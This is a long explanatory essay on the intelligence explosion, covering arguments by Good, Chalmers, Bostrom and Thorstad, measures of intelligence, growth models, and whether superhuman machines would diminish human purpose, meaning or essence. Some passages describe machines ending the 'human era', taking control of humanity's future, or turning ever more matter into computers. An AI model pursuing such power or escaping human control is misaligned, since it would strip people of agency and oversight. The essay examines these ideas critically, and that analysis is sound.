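# What an Intelligence Explosion Would Mean for Human Purpose and Value

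## The claim of an intelligence explosion, and how it reaches questions of value

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence to a level far above the human one. It would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. Some writers also speak of a "singularity", meaning the break in human history that such a rise would cause.

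Most of the literature on an intelligence explosion is about whether it could happen and whether people would survive it. It also includes claims that the human era would be over, or that people would have nothing worth doing left. These claims need separate support, because facts about machines do not settle what a human life is worth or what anyone should live for.

### Good's argument

The classic statement comes from the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). With the steps numbered, it runs:

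1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to show people how to control it.

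In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spells out how better machines could lead to an intelligence explosion. People would build the first ultraintelligent machine, so it would be within the range of what people can design. Because the machine would be better at design than people are, it could go beyond that range and build something more intelligent than itself. Its successor would be a better designer still, and could build a more intelligent machine in turn. The argument assumes that each gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis and regards it as the most promising target for an opponent.

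Good's argument is also conditional on someone building an ultraintelligent machine. He separately predicted that this would probably happen within the twentieth century, and it did not. Even if humans or machines were able to build a successor to such a machine, they might not do so.

In his remark about the last invention, Good wrote only that people would not need to invent anything more. They could still have reasons to invent, just as people who could buy all their vegetables still grow some, knowing they don't need to.

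### Vinge's human era and Chalmers's ladder

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that humans would have the technical means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." He wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth. He thought that Good had seen the mechanism but had not followed it to its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

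"The human era" could end with human extinction, or with humans living on while other beings decide what happens to them. Vinge thought extinction might not be the scariest outcome, and he asked his readers to consider the different ways people treat animals. Readers can easily infer from the phrase that humans would also cease to be important. Vinge's comparison with animals suggests this, but he gives no argument for it, and it is a different kind of claim from a prediction about who will be in charge.

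Good himself took nearly the opposite view, opening his paper with the claim that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. The disagreement is partly factual, since Good reasoned about a docile machine, while Vinge thought that any attempt to confine one was impractical. But Good also presented the machine as a means to human survival and Vinge presented it as the end of the human era, so knowing that the machine is coming is not enough to decide whether to welcome it.

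Chalmers made the claim more exact by separating three levels that the word "superhuman" runs together:

- **AI** is artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human.
- **AI+** is artificial intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent human.
- **AI++** is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

He calls the top level superintelligence. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's widely used definition, a superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

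Chalmers argues that there will be AI before long, that if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. He qualifies each step with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so a person can accept the argument without expecting sudden change.

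He also stipulates, for the sake of the argument, that intelligence depends only on behaviour. A system counts as AI++ if its outputs are good enough, whether or not it is conscious. This makes the conclusion easier to defend, but leaves open whether an AI++ would have any experiences, or a life that could go well or badly for it.

When Chalmers wrote about the subject, he complained that academics had mostly left it to internet forums and popular books. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton co-wrote a white paper warning of an intelligence explosion with OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic and others, though they called the event far from certain, as Bradley Olson reported in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (2026). In November METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier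 and credited much of the gain to AI itself, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving". This was a forecast. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, which covered his statement, pointed out that superintelligence remains hypothetical and that there is no agreed threshold for its arrival.

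### The evaluative premise

Even if Chalmers is right and AI++ exists, nothing yet follows about the worth of human lives or about what has a point. His claim only compares how well machines and humans perform cognitive tasks. This is an instance of the difficulty David Hume raised in the eighteenth century about inferring what ought to be so from what is so. To reach a conclusion about human worth, an argument also needs an evaluative premise, a claim about value that connects the claim about machines to the conclusion about people.

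Here is a short specimen:

1. Machines will surpass people in every intellectual activity.
2. What is surpassed loses its point.
3. So human intellectual activity will lose its point.

The gloomy conclusion that an intelligence explosion would make all human intellectual activity pointless depends on the premise that an activity loses its point once machines surpass people at it. An intelligence explosion would result in machines surpassing people, but it would not establish that premise. If an activity instead keeps its point as long as someone has good reason to enjoy it, the same machines would not threaten every intellectual activity.

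The specimen premise, that being surpassed makes an activity pointless, also proves too much. Almost everyone is already surpassed by someone else at almost everything they do. If the premise were true, most human thinking would have been pointless long before the first computer, and an intelligence explosion would be bad news only for the few people who are the best in the world at something. A defender can retreat to the weaker claim that an activity loses its point when something better is available to do the job instead. That is plausible for working out logarithm tables by hand, but much less plausible for talking with a friend, where it is hard to say what "the job" would be.

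People can overlook the missing premise because phrases used in the debate, such as "left far behind," describe a gap in performance but also sound like a judgment about the worth of whoever is behind.

Chalmers distinguishes what is good from a person's own standpoint, for them and those they care about, from what is good from a relatively neutral standpoint. He writes that the wholesale replacement of humans by nonhuman systems would plausibly be bad from the personal standpoint, but that there is a case that it would be good from the neutral one, at least for someone who ties the objective value of lives to intelligence and complexity. The case depends entirely on that condition, so anyone who thinks the value of a life depends on love or joy can accept all of Chalmers's predictions and still regard the replacement as a catastrophe.

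Reassuring conclusions need a premise about value as much as alarming ones do. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported Wang's statement that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Part of his worry was that people might lose control of the machines. But he also called for a future in which all humans have more agency, which presupposes that human agency is worth having even where machines would make better decisions. Many readers will agree with him, but this is a claim about value, which no measurement of AI progress could establish.

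### The terms for value

The weaker version of the specimen premise looks right for logarithm tables and wrong for friendship because the two have different kinds of value. A thing has **instrumental value** when it is worth having because it leads to something else, as a painkiller does. It has **final value** when it is worth having for its own sake, as freedom from pain arguably is. Many things have both. People want knowledge, for example, because of what it lets them do and also because they want to understand. An intelligence explosion directly affects the instrumental value of human effort, since a machine that gets the result faster and more cheaply makes the effort a poor means to it. Whether the effort also had final value, and whether that would survive, is a separate question.

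**Moral status** is the standing by which a being's interests or rights count for their own sake. Kicking a dog, for example, wrongs the dog itself and not just its owner. Chalmers defines his ladder by behaviour, so a machine's place on it does not settle whether the machine has moral status, which may depend on whether it can feel anything. The arrival of a more intelligent being also does not settle how much humans count. Good proposed a "Meta-Golden Rule", which Vinge paraphrases as treating your inferiors as you would have your superiors treat you. The rule would be pointless if lower intelligence already cancelled a being's claim to decent treatment.

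**Purpose** here mainly means a reason for doing something that organises a person's effort over time. Raising a child is a purpose, and so is restoring an old boat. The word can also mean what a thing was made to do, as in the purpose of a valve. A person can have plenty to live for without having been made for anything, but arguments about humanity's purpose can shift from one sense to the other.

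**Meaning in life** is whatever makes a life worthwhile in a way that neither pleasure nor moral goodness alone does. Having a purpose does not guarantee meaning, because someone might organise thirty years around a petty grudge.

### Three accounts of meaning in life

The philosopher Susan Wolf's *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010) gives the best-known recent account of meaning. Wolf says meaning arises "when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness", so a person must care about something that is worth caring about. The person must also be able to do something about it or with it, and be actively engaged in doing so. In a discussion excerpted in *The Worthy Life* (2011), the philosopher Todd May gives examples in which one of these conditions is missing. Someone who feeds the poor but is unmoved by the work lacks meaning in Wolf's sense. So does someone with a passion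 for tiddlywinks, because the game is not worthy of a life's devotion.

The meaning of "objective" in Wolf's account is contested. According to *Fitting Fulfilment* (2018), the objective element must be independent of the person, ground the person's fulfilment, and be something the person can recognise as the source of that fulfilment.

An intelligence explosion can affect meaning through Wolf's third condition, active engagement, a route the specimen premise misses. After an explosion, a researcher who has given her working life to a malaria vaccine may care as much as ever, and the end of malaria is as worthy as ever, but a machine has finished the vaccine and left her nothing to do about it. How much she has lost depends on whether she loved the prospect of a vaccine or her own work on it, which a machine cannot deliver. *susan wolf on meaning in life* (2016), a blog post on Wolf's book,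 raises a doubt that bears on the researcher's case. It suggests that people who love philosophy or music surely value their own doing of it, and perhaps what comes of the doing, which is hard to describe as something "outside of ourselves".

On a purely subjective account, a life's meaning depends on the person's relation to what he or she cares about, whether or not those things are worthy. *Meaning in Life and Becoming More Fulfilled* defends a view of this type, on which becoming more fulfilled makes a life meaningful for the person living it. Wolf objects with a version of Sisyphus, the figure from Greek myth who must roll a stone uphill for ever, in which he has every feeling that could matter for meaning, including delight in the task. She holds that his labour is still futile, and that this is evidence that his life lacks meaning. The paper replies that a life devoted to activities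 of no objective value need not be pointless or futile. Daan Evers (2017), in *Meaning in life and the metaphysics of value*, also denies that counterexamples to subjectivism show a need for objective value. If the subjectivists are right, the superiority of machines would matter only through its effect on people. Whether an intelligence explosion would drain lives of meaning would then be largely a psychological question about whether people would go on caring, and finding fulfilment, once they knew that machines did everything better.

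Religious accounts place the source of meaning in God. The Westminster Shorter Catechism of 1647, a Protestant teaching text, begins by saying that the chief end of human beings is to glorify God and enjoy him for ever. Nobody can do that for someone else, so a more intelligent machine would not take the task away. Believers are also used to the idea of an intelligence incomparably greater than their own, and few have concluded that human life is therefore pointless. This suggests that being surpassed is not enough to make life pointless, though the comparison is limited because most believers do not think of God as competing with people for their work. A religious account could still be harder to defend if it based humanity's special place before God on intellect, because a machine might then appear to have a better claim to that place.

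## Intelligence and explosion: what would grow, how fast and how far

Good's description of a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task requires only a comparison between the two. The claim that intelligence would explode also requires a measure of how much it would grow. Someone who predicts a thousandfold rise has to explain what would rise and what unit would measure it.

How far intelligence grows also matters for conclusions about human life. A machine slightly better than the best living mathematician would change little for most mathematicians, since other people already surpass them. But a machine as far beyond mathematicians as they are beyond mice, roughly Chalmers's standard for AI++, might do mathematics that no mathematician could follow.

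### The Legg-Hutter measure

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a single scale for measuring the intelligence of humans, animals and machines. They start from the informal definition that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a person or a chess program. An environment is whatever responds to those actions with new observations and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible.

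In one of their examples, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and a player guesses how many heads will come up. A correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best strategy is to guess "one" every round. An intelligent player would also eventually notice if the coins were biased and change the guess.

To get from one game to a general score, Legg and Hutter add up an agent's expected performance over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all count equally. The simpler ones count more, where the complexity of an environment is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The score of an agent π is

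Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here μ ranges over the environments, K(μ) is the complexity of μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, which never exceeds 1. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment whose program is ten bits longer than another's has about a thousandth of its weight.

The preference for simplicity comes from Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, and Legg and Hutter take this as a sign that people already treat the use of Occam's razor as part of intelligence.

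On this scale IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because it can only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation scores higher, because it can learn simple regularities in almost every environment. Legg and Hutter did not know how high a human would score. Because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses, they wondered whether people might score no higher than some learning algorithms. No computer can calculate the scores exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. The measure gives "more intelligent than a human" a definite meaning, but the human score remains unknown.

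The ranking also depends heavily on the weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's performance in those of 100 bits or less almost completely determines its score. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments, but they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Some bias is unavoidable, because if infinitely many weights add up to a finite total, a finite group of environments must carry nearly all of it, but that group need not be the simplest environments.

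Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much freedom this leaves. The length of a program, and so the weight, depends on the idealised computer that runs it, called a universal Turing machine. They construct weights that heavily favour one environment, in which an agent that departs from a chosen pattern of behaviour never receives reward again. Suitable weights can bring the score of any behaviour that a computer can carry out arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI, the theoretical agent that scores highest on its own weights, can score close to the minimum on others. They conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". These weights are contrived, and a defender of the measure can reasonably ask for a natural choice of computer instead, but Leike and Hutter report that attempts to find one have been unsuccessful.

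Leike and Hutter prove that if every computable environment counts, no agent does at least as well as another in all of them and better in at least one. That test would compare agents' intelligence without weights, but it can't rank any agent above another. A story from Legg and Hutter suggests why. A man lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to them one at a time and asks "Yes or no?" Each "yes" wins the note, so by the thirteenth round any sensible player says "yes" without hesitation. This time "yes" gets the player shot, while someone not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive.

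Any way of behaving, however clever, does badly in some possible environment. So Good's machine could surpass people at every intellectual activity on a list, but that result would depend on which activities somebody had chosen to include. The machine that did best at proving a list of theorems might not do best on a list that included calming a frightened child.

### Ceilings and changes of scale

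Legg-Hutter intelligence scores run from 0 to 1, and AIXI has the highest. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. No real computer could run AIXI. But if there is a most intelligent possible agent, intelligence cannot grow without limit. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) accepts that, at face value, this rules out an intelligence explosion.

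He illustrates the point with games. In a world containing only tic-tac-toe, perfect play would be easy to learn, and after that nobody could behave more intelligently, however fast their computer. Chess also has a perfect strategy, though finding it would take more computing than anyone could do in practice. Suppose 1 stands for perfect chess and a program's intelligence at time t equals t. Its intelligence then rises steadily through 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 to 1.

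If we measure the same program by 1/(1 − I) instead of I, its scores become 2, 10 and 100, and they go to infinity as it approaches perfect play. The program has made the same moves, but the graph now shows an explosion. Hutter thinks the original scale is more plausible, because a program that has gone from t to t + 0.001 is only a tiny bit better.

Chalmers concedes that if Good's argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore allows only measures that fit our intuitive judgments well enough. This is reasonable for worms, dogs and people, where the order is obvious and the gaps seem large. It helps less above the human level, where the supposed explosion would take place, because nobody has any practice in judging gaps in intelligence there.

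Growth in intelligence would matter even if intelligence had an upper limit. Hutter notes that among agents close to the limit, a tiny advantage might decide who survives and who has power, somewhat as a split second decides a race. No one knows how far below the limit humans are. Hutter doubts that people are already nearly optimal at achieving their goals, but says he cannot rule it out. There is no good reason to think that evolution brought us close to the limit.

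But if a small lead in intelligence can decide who has power, a large difference in power is poor evidence of a large difference in intelligence. Humans might lose control of their future to machines only modestly better at thinking.

### Speed, and who would notice

Some accounts of an intelligence explosion are about speed. In one that Chalmers takes from Ray Solomonoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky, computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' working time. Once the designers are programs running on the new computers, each doubling halves the calendar time needed for the next, from two years to one, then to six months, then to three. These intervals add up to four years, so there would be infinitely many doublings in that time. Physical limits would stop the process before then, but perhaps not until computers were enormously faster.

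Chalmers and Hutter both distinguish a gain in speed from a gain in intelligence. Hutter observes that if an agent and everything around it speed up by the same factor, their interactions stay the same. If only the agent speeds up, it has longer to think between observations, which should improve its decisions, though there may be a limit to what anyone can work out from a fixed amount of information. A program that did a hundred years of human thinking every afternoon would be extremely useful, but every thought it had might be one that a person could have had. It would therefore pose a different challenge from AI++ to someone who wonders whether human minds are inferior in kind.

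Hutter then asks who would see the explosion. He imagines a society of software minds living in a simulated world on ever faster computers. If their world speeds up with them, these insiders notice only that the world outside seems to slow down. Human outsiders could record the insiders' activity and play it back slowly until their equipment fell too far behind. After that, the activity might look like random noise, because perfectly compressed information has no pattern an observer could detect. Hutter asks in what sense an intelligence explosion has happened if neither group experiences one.

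His question is best taken narrowly. People who cannot follow an engineer's calculations can see that the bridge stays up, and outsiders could judge the insiders by new medicines or proofs, if the insiders chose to send any. Hutter also describes an outward explosion, in which machines turn more and more matter into computers. Outsiders would notice that soon enough, since they would be competing for the same matter and would probably have to flee. In both cases they would observe the products or the power of the machines and infer the intelligence. (Hutter predicts separately that individual lives will lose value once software can copy them cheaply, which depends on the copying and would follow without any explosion.)

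### Is there one thing to grow?

All this assumes that intelligence is one quantity. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) lists Jesse Prinz, Chris Nunn and Francis Heylighen, all writing in 2012, among those who question whether the concept of general intelligence is sound or applies to this case. In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, Prinz also objects that Chalmers's argument "proves both too much and too little". Prinz says the reasoning, if it worked, would show that the singularity already exists.

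The usual evidence for general intelligence is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Many psychologists explain this by a common factor, which they call *g*. Chalmers notes that critics regard *g* as a statistical artefact. He adds that even if *g* is real, abilities that go together in people need not go together in machines. A person's arithmetic and vocabulary develop in the same brain and are affected by the same schooling and childhood illnesses. Deep Blue, by contrast, was built only to play chess and could not converse.

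The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2017 that intelligence depends on its situation. A physicist's brain is much like a hunter's from twenty thousand years ago, and much of the difference in what they can do comes from books, instruments and colleagues. If that is right, a better brain might achieve only a little more in the same surroundings, and improving those surroundings might make a much bigger difference.

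In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed talking about power instead of intelligence, where power means roughly the ability to change one's environment. Power is easier to observe than intelligence, and it is what matters for safety. But talking about power weakens any argument that humans would be insignificant because machines were superior. A government has far more power than any of its citizens, and hardly anyone concludes that the citizens matter less.

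### Chalmers's argument without intelligence

Chalmers expected doubts of this kind and restated his argument so that it does not mention intelligence. The new version uses two capacities. G is self-amplifying, which means that more of it brings a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have it. H is any capacity that we care about. The argument then runs:

1. People can create systems with more of G than people have, and G is self-amplifying in those systems and their successors.
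2. Any level of H, however high, comes with a high enough level of G.
3. So, absent defeaters, both G and H will rise far beyond the human level.

G might be the ability to program, for example, and H a particular kind of reasoning. The argument does not depend on whether general intelligence exists, so the doubts about *g* no longer count directly against it.

They do affect the choice of H, because each capacity now needs its own evidence. Chalmers mentions the capacities to do science, to do philosophy, to take over the world, to bring about world peace and to be happy, and says that a link with G is more plausible for science than for happiness. He adds that G might go with the ability to *create* systems that have H, even if it does not go with H itself. For example, highly intelligent but unhappy designers could still create happy systems.

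The link in the second premise can also be very weak. Suppose H is the number of digits in G. When G rises from ten to a billion, a hundred-millionfold increase, H rises from two to ten. The premise is true, since H eventually passes every level, but someone who cared only about H would see a fivefold improvement and might not find it remarkable.

The restatement therefore divides the idea of being surpassed into separate claims about H for different abilities. An explosion in programming could leave a woman who prides herself on her mathematics far behind, while a man who prides himself on his patience with his children stays where he was.

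### Gains that last and gains that fade

Both versions of the argument rest on the proportionality thesis, applied either to intelligence or to G. Suppose the thesis holds and each generation of machines is 10% more capable than the last. After ten generations the machines are about 2.6 times as capable as at the start, and after 73 they are more than a thousand times as capable.

Now suppose instead that each gain is only 90% as large as the one before, so that the gains run 10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on. Every generation is still better than its predecessor, but the total never passes about 2.65 times the starting level, however long the process continues. The ceiling is very sensitive to how quickly the gains shrink:

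| Each gain, compared with the one before | Highest level the machines ever approach (start = 1) |
|---|---|
| 50% as large | 1.21 |
| 90% as large | 2.65 |
| 95% as large | 7.0 |
| 99% as large | about 17,000 |
| Equally large | no limit |

The top row is Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns. A thousandfold increase would require each gain to be at least about 98.6% as large as the one before.

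Early results would hardly distinguish these futures. After three generations, capability would be 1.30 times the starting level if each gain were 90% of the previous one, and 1.33 times if each were 99%. An observer at that stage would have to measure capability to within a couple of per cent to know whether the process would stall or multiply capability by thousands.

Converting generations into dates also requires knowing how long each generation lasts. Seventy-three generations would take most of a human lifetime if each lasted a year, but only about seventeen months if each lasted a week.

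### Bostrom's growth model

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the best-known attempt to put the process on a clock. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, sets out its basic equation:

dI/dt = O / R

The left side is the rate at which a system's intelligence, I, changes over time. O is optimization power, the effort put into improving the system. R is recalcitrance, how hard the system is to improve. As the system becomes more intelligent, it can contribute more of the effort itself, so O grows, and how this affects the rate of improvement depends on R.

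In Bostrom's most dramatic case R falls as intelligence rises, in proportion to 1/I, so the system gets easier to improve the better it becomes. Thorstad reports the results. Intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold shortly before the end of month 18, and goes to infinity at 18 months. This equation reproduces those figures:

dI/dt = k · I · (1 + I), with I = 1 at the start and k = (ln 2)/18 per month

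In the bracket, 1 stands for the work of outside designers and I for the system's work on itself. The I in front of the bracket comes from the falling recalcitrance. If the outside designers worked alone, intelligence would double every 18 months. With the system's help, the solution is

I / (1 + I) = ½ · 2^(t/18)

At 7.5 months the right-hand side is about two-thirds, so intelligence (I) equals 2. It reaches 10 at about 15.5 months, 100 at about 17.7 months, and 1,000 a week later. At 18 months the right-hand side equals 1, and no finite value of I satisfies the equation.

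Different assumptions about recalcitrance (R) give very different results. With the same effort and starting speed, intelligence reaches 3 after 18 months if recalcitrance stays constant, but about 2.1 if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. After ten years, the figures are roughly 200 and 7. Benthall shows that when recalcitrance rises in this way, growth settles to a constant rate and there is no explosion. He thinks such a rise is plausible because a system would find the easy improvements first.

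Benthall also complains that Bostrom gives no units for any of these quantities and never defines intelligence in a way that would let anyone measure it. This makes the infinity at 18 months less impressive, because it depends on the choice of scale. Measured by I/(1 + I), the left side of the solution above, the same process rises smoothly from 0.5 to 1, a single doubling in 18 months. This is Hutter's chess example in reverse. To show that one description is right and the other is an artefact, a defender would have to tie I to something outside the equation, such as the time it takes to solve a particular class of problems.

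### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

Thorstad is willing to grant that the concept of general intelligence makes sense and that machines may come close to the human level, but he gives five reasons against the growth assumptions.

He first argues that the burden of proof lies with those who predict an intelligence explosion. Rapid growth is common but rarely continues over many orders of magnitude, so he thinks the prediction needs extraordinary evidence. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model published in 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026 if the trend continued. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. The example is a good reason to be wary of extrapolating from past growth, but by itself it can't show that growth in machine intelligence will level off too.

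Thorstad expects growth to flatten because good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Computer chips kept improving on schedule between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of the research behind them fell by a factor of eighteen, and the industry made up for it with far more people and money. Thorstad argues that the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so handing them to machines would not remove it.

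This also undermines Bostrom's main argument for falling recalcitrance. According to Thorstad, Bostrom relied on the idea that computer systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort. But the effort was growing throughout, which suggests that recalcitrance was rising.

His next two reasons are bottlenecks and physical limits. A process can run no faster than its slowest essential part. If a tenth of a program's running time can't be improved, the whole program can never run more than ten times as fast. Better machines also need mines, factories and electricity, which nobody can make a thousand times more efficient overnight. Some technologies are already close to physical limits, such as transistors, which are only about ten times as wide as an atom. These are strong objections to infinite growth and to a thousandfold rise within months, but they are much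 weaker against the claim that machines will considerably exceed people, since nothing suggests that the human brain is just below the physical limits.

His last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-millionfold between 1972 and 2022. Anyone who thinks intelligence keeps pace with hardware must explain what it means for computers to have become 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

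The chess result is less damaging than it looks, again because of the scale. In chess ratings, a 400-point lead means that a player should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and an 800-point lead means about a hundred to one. A rating that rises linearly therefore represents exponential growth in the odds. The objection is stronger for weather forecasts if they are measured in something people use directly, such as days of warning before a storm.

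Thorstad also objects, on more philosophical grounds, to an example that Chalmers uses as part of his defense of the proportionality thesis. Chalmers suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also says that Chalmers switches from intelligence to design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. Using design ability throughout would not help, because Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything, and his achievements are themselves evidence that the gap between him and an average person was large.

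I. J. Good made the same slide when he counted designing machines as one intellectual activity among others, but his argument avoids the problem because he defined an ultraintelligent machine as better than people at all of them. Chalmers can avoid it too, by making design ability his G and dropping the claim about intelligence. The explosion would then be, in the first place, an explosion in the ability to design AI systems, which nearly everyone who has ever lived has lacked and does not seem to have missed.

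### The defenders' case, and what a faster pace would show

The more recent case for an explosion relies more on large numbers of AI systems than on a single system of unlimited intelligence. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes this case in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). The paper estimates that the world's human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI research effort could grow about 25-fold a year, because the computing power available to run models was increasing about 2.5-fold a year and the efficiency with which they run about tenfold.

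While AI does only a small share of the world's research, its growth rate has little effect on the total. But if AI's research effort equaled the human contribution and was still growing 25-fold a year, total effort would grow about thirteenfold over the next year. Forethought concludes that AI would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

This is a better answer to Thorstad than Chalmers's remark about Turing. If ideas become harder to find, research can keep its pace as long as effort grows faster than difficulty. The difficulty of improving computer chips rose 18-fold in 43 years, and here effort would rise 25-fold in one. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. Forethought accepts that progress would be slower in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development and high-energy physics. It also expects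 the largest training runs to hit limits, including the supply of power, after growing roughly another 10,000-fold. It describes an enormous surge that eventually ends, which is quite different from Bostrom's curve.

Forethought also uses a different unit. It measures AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who would be needed to contribute as much. Its basic estimate of 25-fold growth assumes that all the progress goes into running more AI researchers and none into making them more intelligent. A vast number of AI systems, none more intelligent than a good human scientist, could therefore replace people as the main source of discoveries and make a century's worth of them in a decade.

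METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled in a year, and attributed much of the increase to AI. This is evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development, but a single doubling is not enough to determine which of the curves above we are on, because it fits both gains that will soon fade and gains that will last. Telling them apart would take a series of such estimates and a way to separate AI's contribution from that of extra staff and chips, since a company that bought twice as many computers would probably also speed up.

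Even a perfect series would measure only the pace of AI research, one of many capacities that could be substituted for Chalmers's H. It would provide very little evidence about whether machines had become wiser or funnier than people, or better judges of which research is worth doing. To measure any of these qualities, someone would first have to define what counts as better. That may be feasible for judging research, because one can wait to see which projects succeed. It is not clear that a sense of humour can be measured on a scale at all, or that anybody would trust an AI company's claim about who was ahead.

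## Human essence: whether intelligence is what makes us human

Machines might pull ahead of people in reasoning and nowhere else, and many people would still feel that they had lost more than a contest. Reason has long been the favourite answer to the question of what a human being is. The worry runs:

1. Human beings are essentially rational animals.
2. Machines will exceed human beings in reason.
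3. So human beings will lose what makes them human.

The premise about machines is open to doubt because intelligence may not be a single quantity, but suppose it is true. The premise about humans, that intelligence is what makes us human, has a long history. According to an Aeon essay on what makes people unique, Plato taught that the soul can exist apart from the body because it can reason. Descartes thought that animal bodies were elaborate clockwork, and that humans must also have a separate mind to represent the world. Aristotle believed that plants and animals had souls too, so he had to explain what was special about the human soul.

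### Aristotle's function argument

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks what the best human life is. He observes that a flute player does well by playing the flute well, and a sculptor by sculpting well. If people also have a characteristic function simply as human beings, then a good human life would consist in performing that function well.

Aristotle looked for the function of human beings by ruling out what other living things also do. Plants stay alive and grow, and horses and oxen perceive. What remains is activity guided by reason, so he concluded that the best life is one of reasoning and acting well over a full lifetime.

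Critics doubt that human beings have a function. Aristotle pointed out that carpenters, eyes and hands each have one, but it doesn't follow that a whole person does. The philosopher Bernard Williams added that someone looking for what distinguishes humans could just as well choose lighting fires, since no other animal does that either.

Aristotle was looking for what separates humans from other mortal creatures. He never thought that humans were the only reasoners or the best ones. He believed that the gods think too, and he recommended the life of contemplation partly because it is the one most like theirs. This gives him a reply to the objection that if his method of elimination drops perception because horses share it, it should also drop reason once computers share it, and there may be nothing left.

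Medieval Christians who adopted the definition of humans as rational animals also believed in angels, whose intellects they ranked above the human one. Thomas Aquinas distinguished intellect, the inward grasp of a truth, from reason, the step-by-step inquiry that leads to it, and held that angels do not need such inquiry. Calling humans rational animals therefore placed them above the beasts and below the angels. People held this view for centuries without concluding that the existence of angels made them less human.

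### Essential, unique and unsurpassed

The argument treats three different claims about a trait as if they were one. A trait is **essential** to humans if nothing could be human without it, and **unique** to humans if nothing else has it. Humans have it **to the highest degree** if nothing else has more of it.

A trait can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. Humans are the only living primates with a true chin, but a child born without one is still human. On many views, having a body is essential to being human, but other animals have bodies too. People throw harder and more accurately than any other animal, but nobody stops being human by losing the use of an arm or because a machine can throw harder.

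Horses have always outrun people, and this has never changed what a human being is. A defender of the argument will reply that nobody thought running was essential to humans. But running is more central to horses, and they are still the same kind of animal they were in 1800, even though cars outran them in the twentieth century and replaced them in nearly all their work.

Even if reason is essential to being human, it does not follow that machines that reason better than we do would take away what makes us human. Their superiority would mean only that humans do not have reason to the highest degree. A person who can follow a proof can still follow it after a machine has found a shorter one.

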